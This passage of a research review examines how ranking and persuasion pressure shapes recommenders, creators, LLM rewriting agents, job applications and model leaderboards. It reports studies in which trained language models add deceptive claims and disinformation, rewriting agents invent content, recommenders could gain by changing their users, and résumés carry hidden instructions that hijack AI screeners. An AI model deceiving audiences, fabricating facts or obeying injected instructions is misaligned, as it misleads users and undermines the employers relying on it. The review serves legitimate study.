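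Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether they wanted to see more like them. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side hardly changed. Ranking by what people say they want is therefore also an imperfect way to reduce political hostility on a platform.

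The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged each tweet in a survey rather than while scrolling. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm may have shaped the chronological list too. Creators who have learned what the algorithm rewards may write that way for everyone, and people often follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them.

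### Systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender can improve its score by predicting users better, or by changing them so that they click more or become easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for such changes, which is why the news site in the previous section dropped its topic.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner might start to exploit its influence over its own input data. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in that data. Suppose a platform gives ten versions of its recommender to ten groups of users, and after a month copies the version with the most clicks. One version may have won because it drove away people who seldom click, or made the rest more fond of outrage. Even if no version was designed to do this, the selection favours whichever did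 it most. In small simulations, Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop of such selection could produce learners that gained by shifting their data. Their remedy was to rotate the learners among the groups, so that no version benefits from the users it has changed.

It is harder to tell whether real feeds change their users in this way. The two audits of Twitter and X examined each user's feed at a single moment, so they couldn't detect gradual change. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's hostility to the other party, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. That is some evidence against large, quick changes in political feeling, but little evidence either way about slower changes or changes in taste. The experiment also couldn't detect effects that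 work through creators, because they were still writing for the usual algorithms.

### Creators who use generative AI

The models above assume that creators decide what to make, but creators who use a generative tool may leave much of that decision to it. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators who can make content by hand, generate it at no cost, or leave the platform. In this model, content made by hand reflects the creator's taste, while generated content follows the tool's usual output regardless of who uses it.

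Suppose half the creators and half the audience prefer mainstream videos and half prefer niche ones, and the tool produces mainstream videos 80% of the time. In one version of the model, ignoring the platform's commission, a video earns the square root of the ratio of its type's audience share to its type's content share. If everyone uses the tool, a mainstream video earns 0.79 and a niche one 1.58, so a generated video earns 0.95 on average. A creator would earn more by making niche videos by hand only if each cost less than 0.63 to make. If they cost more, everyone keeps using the tool, and total engagement is 5% lower than if the videos matched the audience's tastes.

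The platform can correct this without detecting which videos are generated. Suppose a handmade video costs 0.7 and the platform pays a bonus of 0.1 for any niche video. A creator who makes niche videos by hand earns an extra 0.1, while one who uses the tool earns an extra 0.02 on average. This difference is enough to make handwork the better choice. The model doesn't cover creators who use AI as an assistant and put effort into the result.

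Platforms can converge too when they choose which generative model to offer. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms pick different models and serve two kinds of user with an average quality of 0.85. A third model that is good for most purposes then becomes available. Both platforms switch to it, and average quality falls to 0.84 because one kind of user has lost the model that suited it.

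Generative tools also let creators benefit from one another's work, because a tool can draw on what others have published. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, point out that a creator's hard work may therefore help its rivals. They show that when the best content takes all the attention, or when attention is proportional to quality, there may be no equilibrium in which each creator sticks to one level of effort.

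Ohayon and colleagues' alternative gives each creator a fixed maximum share of attention and grants more of it as the creator's quality rises, regardless of how rivals rank. Suppose two creators have a share of one half each, full effort reduces a creator's payoff by 0.4, and a creator's quality is its own effort times (0.5 + 0.5 × the other's effort). If one works fully, the other gains 0.1 by doing the same, but if neither is working, the first to start loses 0.15. A rival's effort therefore makes one's own more worthwhile. Ohayon and colleagues prove that fixed shares always allow an equilibrium that every creator likes at least as much as any other equilibrium, but creators won't necessarily reach it. In this example, both may stay idle because neither gains by starting alone.

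## What do AI agents do when they are optimised to rank higher?

In most of the models so far, people decide how to respond to a ranking. Several groups of researchers have used language models instead. The language model reads the latest ranking, rewrites its page and resubmits it, and the researchers record how far the page climbs and how its content changes.

Prompting alone works fairly well. In *Automatic Document Editing for Improved Ranking*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a short page, the query it should rank for and some past rankings. They told the model to aim for the highest possible rank while keeping the page very similar to the version it started with. They then entered two of the best prompts in a competition against students who didn't know that some of their rivals were software. On average, the software moved its pages up by more than the students did,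 and crowd workers judged 80% of its pages relevant to the query, compared with about 65% of the students' pages.

### Training on a ranker's orderings

Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained the language model itself. The initials stand for reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. The agents are small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main ranker, E5, converts the query and each page into lists of numbers and ranks pages by how similar their lists are to the query's. Agents see only the resulting order, never the scores. Training has four steps:

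1. Five copies of an untrained model compete for one query. They all start from the same page and rewrite it every round after seeing recent rankings, with a limit of 150 words.
2. From one early round, the researchers save the prompt, the page that came first and the page that came last.
3. They repeat this for 450 queries, which gives one pair of pages per query.
4. They adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the first-placed pages and less likely to write the last-placed ones.

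The fourth step uses a variant of direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate model of the ranker. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to a page, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. Training raises

log [p(first) / p₀(first)] − log [p(last) / p₀(last)].

The larger this quantity already is for a pair, the less that pair changes the model, which limits how far the model moves from the original.

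Each trained agent then competed against four untrained agents, built on a mix of language models, for 30 rounds on each of 50 new queries. By chance, each agent would win 20% of rounds. The best trained agent, which used a Mistral model, won 60%, while its best rival won 11%. Mistral had been the weakest of the four models before training. The same training helped the other three less. Gemma won 34% of rounds, Qwen 33%, and Llama 24%, the same share as its best rival.

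Much of Mistral's success depended on step 1. Mordo and colleagues also trained a version without simulated rivals, in which the model wrote several variants of a single page. The highest- and lowest-ranked variants formed the training pair.

| Training of the Mistral agent | Rounds won overall | First rounds won | Final rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without simulated rivals | 29% | 50% | 22% |
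| With simulated rivals | 60% | 68% | 66% |

The agent trained without simulated rivals started well, but its untrained opponents caught up by reading the rankings. Mordo and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn both what the ranker prefers and how to compete with opponents who adapt. That probably explains the gap in the final round, but it can't explain the gap in the first, when no opponent has had time to react. Competitions also produce a wider variety of pages than solo rewriting, so they may teach the agent more about the ranker.

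An agent trained on one ranker kept some of its advantage under others. The agent trained on E5 won 27% to 29% of rounds under three rankers it had not been trained on, although under one of them its lead over the best rival was not statistically significant. An agent trained on Contriever won 44% to 58%, with its best result under BM25, a much older formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query. Keeping a ranking rule secret therefore gives a search company only partial protection, since publishers can train their agents on a public ranker first.

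The trained agent rose in the rankings partly by writing better pages. Three crowd workers judged whether each page was relevant to its query, and in the first round the trained agent's pages got an average of 2.73 of the three votes, compared with 1.83 for an untrained rival. By round 30 the rival had reached 2.77 and the trained agent 2.80, yet the trained agent still won two-thirds of the final rounds. Most of its remaining advantage must have come from something that raises a page's rank under E5 but that the workers weren't asked about or couldn't see. However, both averages were so close to the maximum that the votes could not have shown a small difference in relevance.

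### Editing pages for an AI search engine

The agents in these contests know the query and get feedback every round, but real publishers often don't know what people will ask. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods that don't require knowing the query. It used about 1,900 queries in six domains. Three involve recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and three involve answering questions (general web questions, news and debates). A language model rewrote one page according to a general recipe, such as adding statistics, adding quotations or sounding more authoritative. A language model acting as the search engine then answered the query from a handful of pages. The benchmark measured how many places the edit moved the page up or down in the order of citations.

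Only three of the 54 combinations of recipe and domain produced a statistically significant gain, and all three involved retail goods or video games. The most effective recipe, putting a summary at the top of the page, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average, but 61% of them stayed where they were and 13% fell. Adding statistics moved debate pages down by 0.8 places. These results are for GPT-4o-mini as the engine. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no recipe produced a significant gain in any domain. Both are small models from 2024, so current engines may respond differently.

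The order in which the engine read the pages mattered far more. Putting a retail product first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77 places, and the gain was at least 0.70 places in every domain. In a working search engine, a conventional ranker usually decides that order. The RLRF result is therefore relevant to AI search, because E5 and Contriever are the kind of ranker that can choose and order the pages a language model reads.

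These small effects seem to conflict with earlier reports that rewriting a page can double its share of an answer. Puerto and colleagues point to a difference in measurement. The earlier work mostly counted how many words of the answer drew on a page, and an engine can write more about a page without citing it any sooner. The methods also differ, since Wu and colleagues worked out rules from a particular engine's behaviour, whereas C-SEO Bench applied the same recipes to every engine. C-SEO Bench is therefore good evidence that generic tricks have little effect, but weaker evidence about agents that learn from an engine's responses.

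Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of the ten competing pages used a recipe, from one to all ten, testing the two best recipes in the two domains where they worked best. The average gain per adopter shrank steadily as more pages adopted the recipe, and approached zero when all of them had. That final result is largely arithmetic, because early adopters gain only at the expense of the other pages, as in the padding game between two publishers.

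### Do pages become more alike?

The RLRF contests ran in a simulator from *LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), built to repeat ranking competitions without recruiting people each time. *LEMSS* compared untrained language models with students who had competed under the same ranker. The models imitated winning pages, as the students had, and their pages ended up more alike than the students'. In contests among five Gemma agents, only about half the pages in a ranking were still unique by the end.

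These patterns changed little with the ranker but a lot with the language model. In each contest, all the agents ran on the same model and differed only in a short description of who they were, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. This setup probably led to more copying than would occur on a web where publishers use many different tools. The simulation would be closer to reality if most publishers came to rely on one or two models.

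Copying didn't obviously harm the top-ranked pages. Crowd workers rated the quality of the models' pages between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 3, above the students' 2.05 to 2.15, though they found the students' pages slightly more relevant. In contests with five agents instead of four, quality tended to fall slightly over 30 rounds. When Mordo and colleagues told the LEMSS agents not to copy one another, quality and relevance were lower in most rounds. They suggest that this is because top-ranked pages are usually relevant, so agents that can't copy them lose a way to improve.

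### Twenty rounds of rewriting for a fixed ranker

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, followed a larger population of pages and checked whether the features that win still go with quality. They took 20 queries from each of the six domains in C-SEO Bench, with five to ten pages per query. The ranker never changes. Each round goes through these stages:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite orders the pages for each query five times, with the pages shuffled each time, and the simulation averages the results.
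2. **Discriminate.** A simple statistical model compares the top tenth of pages with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, number of headings, citations and variety of vocabulary. It picks the five features that best separate the two groups. The winners' average values on these features become the target profile.
3. **Rewrite.** Each page outside the top tenth has about a 29% chance of a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini moves it towards the profile, with instructions to keep every fact and invent nothing.
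4. **Evaluate.** Every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The simulation makes pages move towards the winning profile, but it doesn't determine in advance whether a close fit to that profile remains a sign of a good page. Gao and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation between fit and quality, which would be 1 if ranking pages by fit and by quality gave the same order, and 0 if fit had no consistent relationship with quality.

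| Domain | Correlation before rewriting | Correlation after 20 rounds | Average quality before | Average quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation between a page's fit to the winning features and its quality fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of six falls would be 1 in 64. The correlation was already weak at the start, averaging 0.12. Average quality across the six domains barely changed, from 2.82 to 2.79.

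To check whether rewriting alone caused the fall, Gao and colleagues ran the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets. The correlation then changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This supports their view that optimising for the ranker weakens the correlation. The debate comparison is less useful, however, because the correlation in that control run started at 0.009 and so had little room to weaken.

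The debate figures also show how noisy the measure is. Before any rewriting, the correlation was 0.104 in the main experiment, 0.050 in a test with a different rule for choosing which pages to rewrite, and 0.009 in the random-target run. The pages were still unedited, so these differences come from chance variation between runs, and they are as large as the reported effect. The correlation also fell unevenly. Most of the average fall came in the first five rounds, but in news the correlation was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and dropped to 0.060 only at the last measurement.

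Gao and colleagues describe their result as a divergence between quality and ranking, but their correlation uses a page's fit to five features, not its rank. A search company would want to know whether the ranker still puts good pages first. It may, because it takes the whole page as input and could respond to qualities that the five features don't capture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured features could account for part of the decline.

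The pages in CHASE hardly became more alike, although the H stands for homogenization. Average similarity between pages for the same query rose slightly in five domains and fell slightly in retail. Unlike agents in the LEMSS contests, which could read the winning pages and copy their sentences, CHASE agents received only targets such as a number of paragraphs or an amount of bold text. Two pages can meet the same targets while saying different things.

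Gao and colleagues used another model to compare 3,472 rewrites with the versions they replaced. It flagged 3.4% of the rewrites for invented content and 2.3% for removed citations. The overall failure rate didn't grow over time, but each check compared a rewrite only with the version just before it, so anything invented in an earlier round would count as part of the original. A page that never reached the top tenth would go through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried an independent 3.4% risk, nearly a fifth of such pages would pick up at least one invention.

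### Persuading a simulated audience

The rankers discussed so far score pages on how well they answer a query. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay true to the source.

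GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each source, the model being trained wrote two messages and each character chose one. One method trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The second also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, with each method, then tested them on 1,024 new sources per task.

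Trained models usually beat their untrained versions, but by small margins. The paper's summary pairs these gains with much larger percentages for harm: a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, while the harms are relative increases from low starting rates. The first two pairings also mix results from different models or training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain in sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation, below the summary's 14.0%, while the Llama model with the 4.9-point gain in vote share had 26.2% more disinformation, above the summary's 22.3%.

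The next table keeps each model and method together for two of the tasks.

| Model and training | Sales: gain in win rate (points) | Sales: pitches with misrepresentation | Social media: gain in win rate (points) | Social media: posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
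| Llama, choices only | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is a change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three extra deceptive pitches in every thousand. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is more serious, at about 31 extra posts in every thousand. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell after training, by 15% with one method and 29% with the other. El and Zou still report an average increase of 71% for this task, because averaging percentage changes gives more weight to those that start from a low rate. Pooling the two models' posts gives a rise from 4.7% to 5.2%, or about 11%.

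Across all three tasks, the unwanted behaviour increased after training in 18 of 20 comparisons. The average relative increases were 29% for misrepresentation in sales, 25% for disinformation in elections, 22% for encouraging unsafe acts and 10% for populist language. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Every trained model again beat its untrained version, but the unwanted behaviour increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose, while election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

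It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from competition. In sales, Qwen gained almost nothing with the main audience while Llama gained about six points, yet Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more. El and Zou compare the trained models only with untrained ones. Training a model on randomly chosen messages, a control like the random targets in CHASE, would show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind.

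The measure of disinformation is narrow, because GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained a number or quantitative claim missing from the source. This catches a post that raises a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. It would also flag a correct figure that the model added from its training data, and it would miss a false claim without a number. For sales, GPT-4o looked for deceptive practices more generally, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't give the material.

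The persuasive gains seem to carry over to people. In a test, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's product pitch in 56% of 925 choices, close to the result with the simulated audience. The significance calculation treats these choices as independent, but each person made many of them and they covered only 49 products, so the true uncertainty is larger. The result also doesn't show that false claims persuaded anyone.

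### Why did one group of trained agents become more faithful?

The results for the RLRF agents seem to contradict El and Zou's. Mordo and colleagues measured faithfulness by having another language model judge what share of the sentences in an edited page the original supports. They adjusted the score so that an unedited page gets 1. In a single round of editing, the trained Mistral agent scored 0.41 and the untrained one 0.35, both well below the students' 0.79. The trained agent was also more faithful than the untrained one in most rounds of the 30-round contests.

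Model size mattered much more than training. An untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.94 for faithfulness and climbed slightly further in the rankings than the trained Mistral agent. In the live contests run by Bardas and colleagues, GPT-4o was about as faithful as the students it competed against. Small models may stray from the source partly because they aren't good at careful editing. If so, training could make them more faithful just by making them better editors.

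This could also help explain the case where El and Zou found an improvement. Disinformation fell in Llama's social media posts, which had the highest starting rate in their main experiment. Training may reduce careless errors in a model that makes many of them and add profitable exaggerations to one that makes few, but testing two models isn't enough to establish this.

The conflict is more likely to come from what the judges reward than from the instructions, since both experiments told the models to stay close to the source. E5 compares a page with a query, and an invented statistic does little to make a page about knee injuries more similar to a question about knee injuries. A shopper choosing between two pitches may well prefer the one that promises soft silicone. Neither judge checks the message against its source, so neither penalises invention directly, but invention is more likely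 to sway the shopper.

The starting texts differ too. In the RLRF tests, all three annotators had judged the original page relevant to the query, so an agent could rank well by staying close to the original text. The last-placed pages in its training data may often have been off topic. A model that has to turn a product description into a more appealing pitch, or a news report into a popular post, has more reason to add something.

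Finally, the two measures can move in opposite directions for the same text. A page that kept more of its original sentences but gained one false number could be more faithful by the RLRF measure and still count as disinformation by El and Zou's. Scoring both sets of texts with both measures would show how much of the disagreement is real, without training any new models.

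## What has AI assistance done to job applications and model leaderboards?

The contests in the last section took place in simulators or small experiments. In online job markets, many applicants already use AI to write to employers, and the platforms record what they wrote and who got the work.

Freelancer.com is one of the largest of these markets. Employers post one-off jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. Writing a proposal that fit the job used to take time, so it suggested that the worker had read the post and could do the work. Economists call this a *costly signal*. It is informative only if good workers find it easier or more worthwhile to send than bad workers do, but a language model can now write a tailored proposal for anyone in seconds.

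### What a tailored application is worth

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26. Prices ranged from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the figure had fallen to $15. The estimates imply that the value of each point fell proportionally more, from about $9 to about $3, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points.

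Employers had good reason to change. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. By 2024, scores no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that workers spent longest on tended to score lowest.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how hiring would change if proposals gave employers no information. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers saw only prices and workers' records. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more and price now mattered more to employers. Employers as a group lost almost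 nothing, because they paid the weaker workers lower wages.

The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation of a more extreme case than the one in the data, since employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight. The figures also depend on a measure of ability that Galdin and Silbert inferred from workers' prices and effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the April 2023 launch of the site's AI tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so Cui and colleagues could compare workers with and without access. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a cover letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters had been the most generic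 benefited most from access.

After the tool launched, the link between tailored letters and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant to talk privately) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailored letters and job offers disappeared. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they also gave less credit to tailored letters written without it. The link with callbacks weakened by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool.

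Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. This makes it harder for newcomers to get started. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied had not yet won a job on the site.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or total hiring in the five months after the launch. This is compatible with the simulation, in which the main change was in who got hired, but doesn't confirm it, because the study didn't measure workers' ability. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the site launched its tool, so comparing employers before and after the launch can't fully separate the effects of the two. Even before the launch, tailoring was only a modest advantage, with one standard deviation more of it raising the chance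 of an offer from about 0.6% to 0.7%.

### When writing help makes applicants easier to judge

An older kind of writing software, which didn't generate text, had a more encouraging effect. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. A random group got help from the software with their résumés, which had fewer errors and were easier to read. Employers hired the jobseekers who got help 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and showed no sign of being less satisfied with them afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), reports that the weakest writers' résumés improved most.

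Some of the 8% may have come at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, because they were competing in the same market. But if good writing had been an important signal of ability, employers who hired people with corrected résumés should have been disappointed. A résumé lists facts about a person, and clearer writing makes them easier to find, but a tailored proposal of 90 words contains few such facts, and much of its value came from the effort of writing it.

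*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) gives a more general account of when AI help makes applicants harder to tell apart. Suppose an expert's cover letter would score 7 without AI and a novice's would score 5. If ChatGPT adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 2.5 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.5. If it adds 2 points to the expert's and 0.5 to the novice's, perhaps because the expert knows what to ask for, the gap grows to 3.5 and the employer can tell them apart more easily. Help unrelated to expertise also makes judging harder, because it makes letters differ in ways that have nothing to do with the job.

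In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues asked 343 people to write cover letters or business pitches, with and without ChatGPT, in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. Another 801 people with relevant experience, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. The researchers estimate that access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. For writers from countries where English isn't the main language, however, access made the evaluators more accurate, because ChatGPT helped experts more than novices.

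The evaluators were poor judges even without ChatGPT. Across the whole experiment, they gave 36% of experts' pitches and 32% of novices' pitches a more than 60% chance of coming from an expert. Calculated from the published counts, their average squared error was 0.304 without ChatGPT and 0.307 with it, a rise of only 1%. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.25. Averaging the logarithms of the errors gives a rise of about 9%, because this puts more weight on changes among the most accurate guesses. The experiment is better evidence that the effect can go in either direction than that employers lost much useful information.

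### AI screeners and the applicant's choice of model

Employers also use language models to read applications. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's chances depend on which model wrote the cover letter. They used ten real job adverts and fifty real CVs for each, half of which matched the job closely and half moderately. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, and nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 evaluations.

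When the evaluators saw only the letters, they broadly agreed on which models wrote the best ones. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above an evaluator's average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below. All the evaluators marked down letters by the two small models that run free on a laptop, so applicants who can't afford a subscription may be at a disadvantage.

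The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CV, as they normally would. The most favoured model's advantage fell to 0.12 points, which is small compared with the 2.25-point gap between close and moderate matches judged on their CVs alone. Pagan and colleagues also calculated what would happen if stronger candidates used a disfavoured model and weaker ones used a favoured model. In the worst pairing, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of the choice of model.

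Some evaluators also favoured their own writing. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average when it also had the CV, but the evaluators as a group scored those letters 0.10 above average, so only part of the 0.22 is self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference. Pagan and colleagues cite larger effects from Xu and colleagues, who found that models chose résumés they had generated over human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time, but that comparison can't separate a model's preference for its own text from a general preference for AI text.

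Measurable features of the writing, such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advert, explained most of the pattern. Applicants could therefore copy what the favoured models do. An employer would also find it hard to choose a neutral screener from a simple test, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was the evaluator most affected by the choice of writer when it saw only letters and the least affected when it also saw CVs.

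Applicants can also hide instructions to the AI screener in their résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Without safeguards, hidden instructions succeeded about 96% of the time. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's own instructions, and stating who was allowed to change the rules, reduced this to below 6%. The models' numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than their pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended on which one came first.

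### Why no screening rule may be able to rescue the letter

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, prove that under certain conditions an employer cannot get much value from material that applicants can manipulate, whatever selection rule it uses. In their model, the employer sees an applicant's record but not another quality that matters for the job. Applicants submit a report on that quality, such as a cover letter or a take-home task. They can inflate the report, and the effort this takes depends on their gaming ability. The employer announces its rule in advance and has a fixed number of places to fill.

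Suppose a place is worth 1 to every applicant, and an applicant who inflates a report by x loses (x/g)², where g is their gaming ability. Ann and Bob have equally good records, but Ann has a hidden quality of 1 and a gaming ability of 10, while Bob has a hidden quality of 0 and a gaming ability of 20. Each would lose 0.01 by reporting 2. Bob would lose less than Ann with any higher report, and less than 0.01 with any lower one. So if a rule gave Ann more than a one-percentage-point better chance than Bob, he would submit the same report as she does.

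If Bob's gaming ability were only 12, a rule could favour Ann by up to 25 points. How far a rule can favour her depends on the gap between their gaming abilities relative to the gap in quality. If gaming ability among people with similar records is spread evenly over a range of 1,000, a gap of 10 is only one percentile. An applicant of quality 0 at the 51st percentile of gaming ability then has nearly as good a chance as an applicant of quality 1 at the 50th, or a better one. Averaged over everyone, hidden quality makes almost no difference to who gets in.

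Qian and Yu prove that as applicants' gaming ability becomes more spread out, the employer's outcome under the best possible rule approaches what it would get by ignoring reports and hiring on records alone. Frankel and Kartik had reached a similar conclusion for rules that give the feature a fixed weight, and the new result also covers rules with several thresholds and rules that offer applicants a choice of lotteries. The result requires the spread to grow, so a tool that added the same amount to everyone's ability wouldn't be enough.

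The proof assumes that, among applicants with equally good records, gaming ability is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. As with the search engine in earlier sections, reports would be more informative if better applicants were also better at gaming.

This assumption probably didn't hold on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT. In Galdin and Silbert's account, tailored proposals were informative because able workers found them easier to write, so a tool that narrowed the differences between writers made their proposals less informative. Removing differences in gaming ability helped the search engine, but on Freelancer.com the differences in how easily people wrote proposals were the useful information. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, but their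 model doesn't include this effect. The Freelancer.com studies therefore show that reports can lose value, but they don't test Qian and Yu's explanation.

### A second route for applicants with weak records

Hiring on records alone shuts out good applicants who haven't had a chance to build a record. To fix this, Qian and Yu propose two tracks. Applicants with strong enough records get in without a report. Some of those who fall short may try to qualify with a report, but the requirement is so demanding that only people with high hidden quality will find it worth trying.

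Suppose nobody's gaming ability exceeds 100, and the employer requires a report of 102. With costs as in the example of Ann and Bob, applicants will inflate their reports by at most their own gaming ability, because inflating further would cost more than the place is worth. Someone of quality 5 has to add 97, so they will apply if their gaming ability is at least 97. Someone of quality 3 needs a gaming ability of at least 99. Nobody of quality below 2 will apply, because they would have to add more than 100, which is more than anyone would find worthwhile.

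Few people qualify, and even fewer do as gaming ability spreads out. If the maximum gaming ability rose to 1,000 and the requirement to 1,002, someone of quality 5 would still need gaming ability within 3 points of the maximum, but a much smaller share of applicants would have it. Qian and Yu prove that, under some further conditions, this simple scheme captures nearly all the benefit any rule could get from reports when the spread is large.

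Producing the report cancels out almost all the value of the place for successful applicants on the second track, so that track is worth having only if they are much better than the people they displace from the first. The employer also has to know the upper limit of gaming ability. If a new AI tool raised that limit from 100 to 120 without the employer noticing, people of quality 0 could gain by submitting a report of 102.

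Employers may also demand too many reports if they ignore the effort applicants put into them. Qian and Yu show that an employer can require reports that take effort worth nearly the full value of the job, yet hire the same people it would have hired without them.

### How votes become a model leaderboard

AI developers also compete in rankings, with models as their entries. LM Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows a visitor two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns these votes into ratings with a formula related to the one that chess federations use. If model A's rating is D points above model B's, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

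1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 200 to 76%. The site fits the ratings to all the votes together, so the gap between two models can be meaningful even if no vote has compared them directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76%. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

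Votes are a proxy for how useful a model is, and developers can raise a model's score in several ways. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. If each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. New votes after release gradually remove the lucky part of the score. But if the versions differ, the developer has also found the one that voters like best, and that advantage remains. Whether it counts as improvement depends on whether the site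 is meant to measure what voters like or how well a model does useful work.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. In one experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from the site's prompts.

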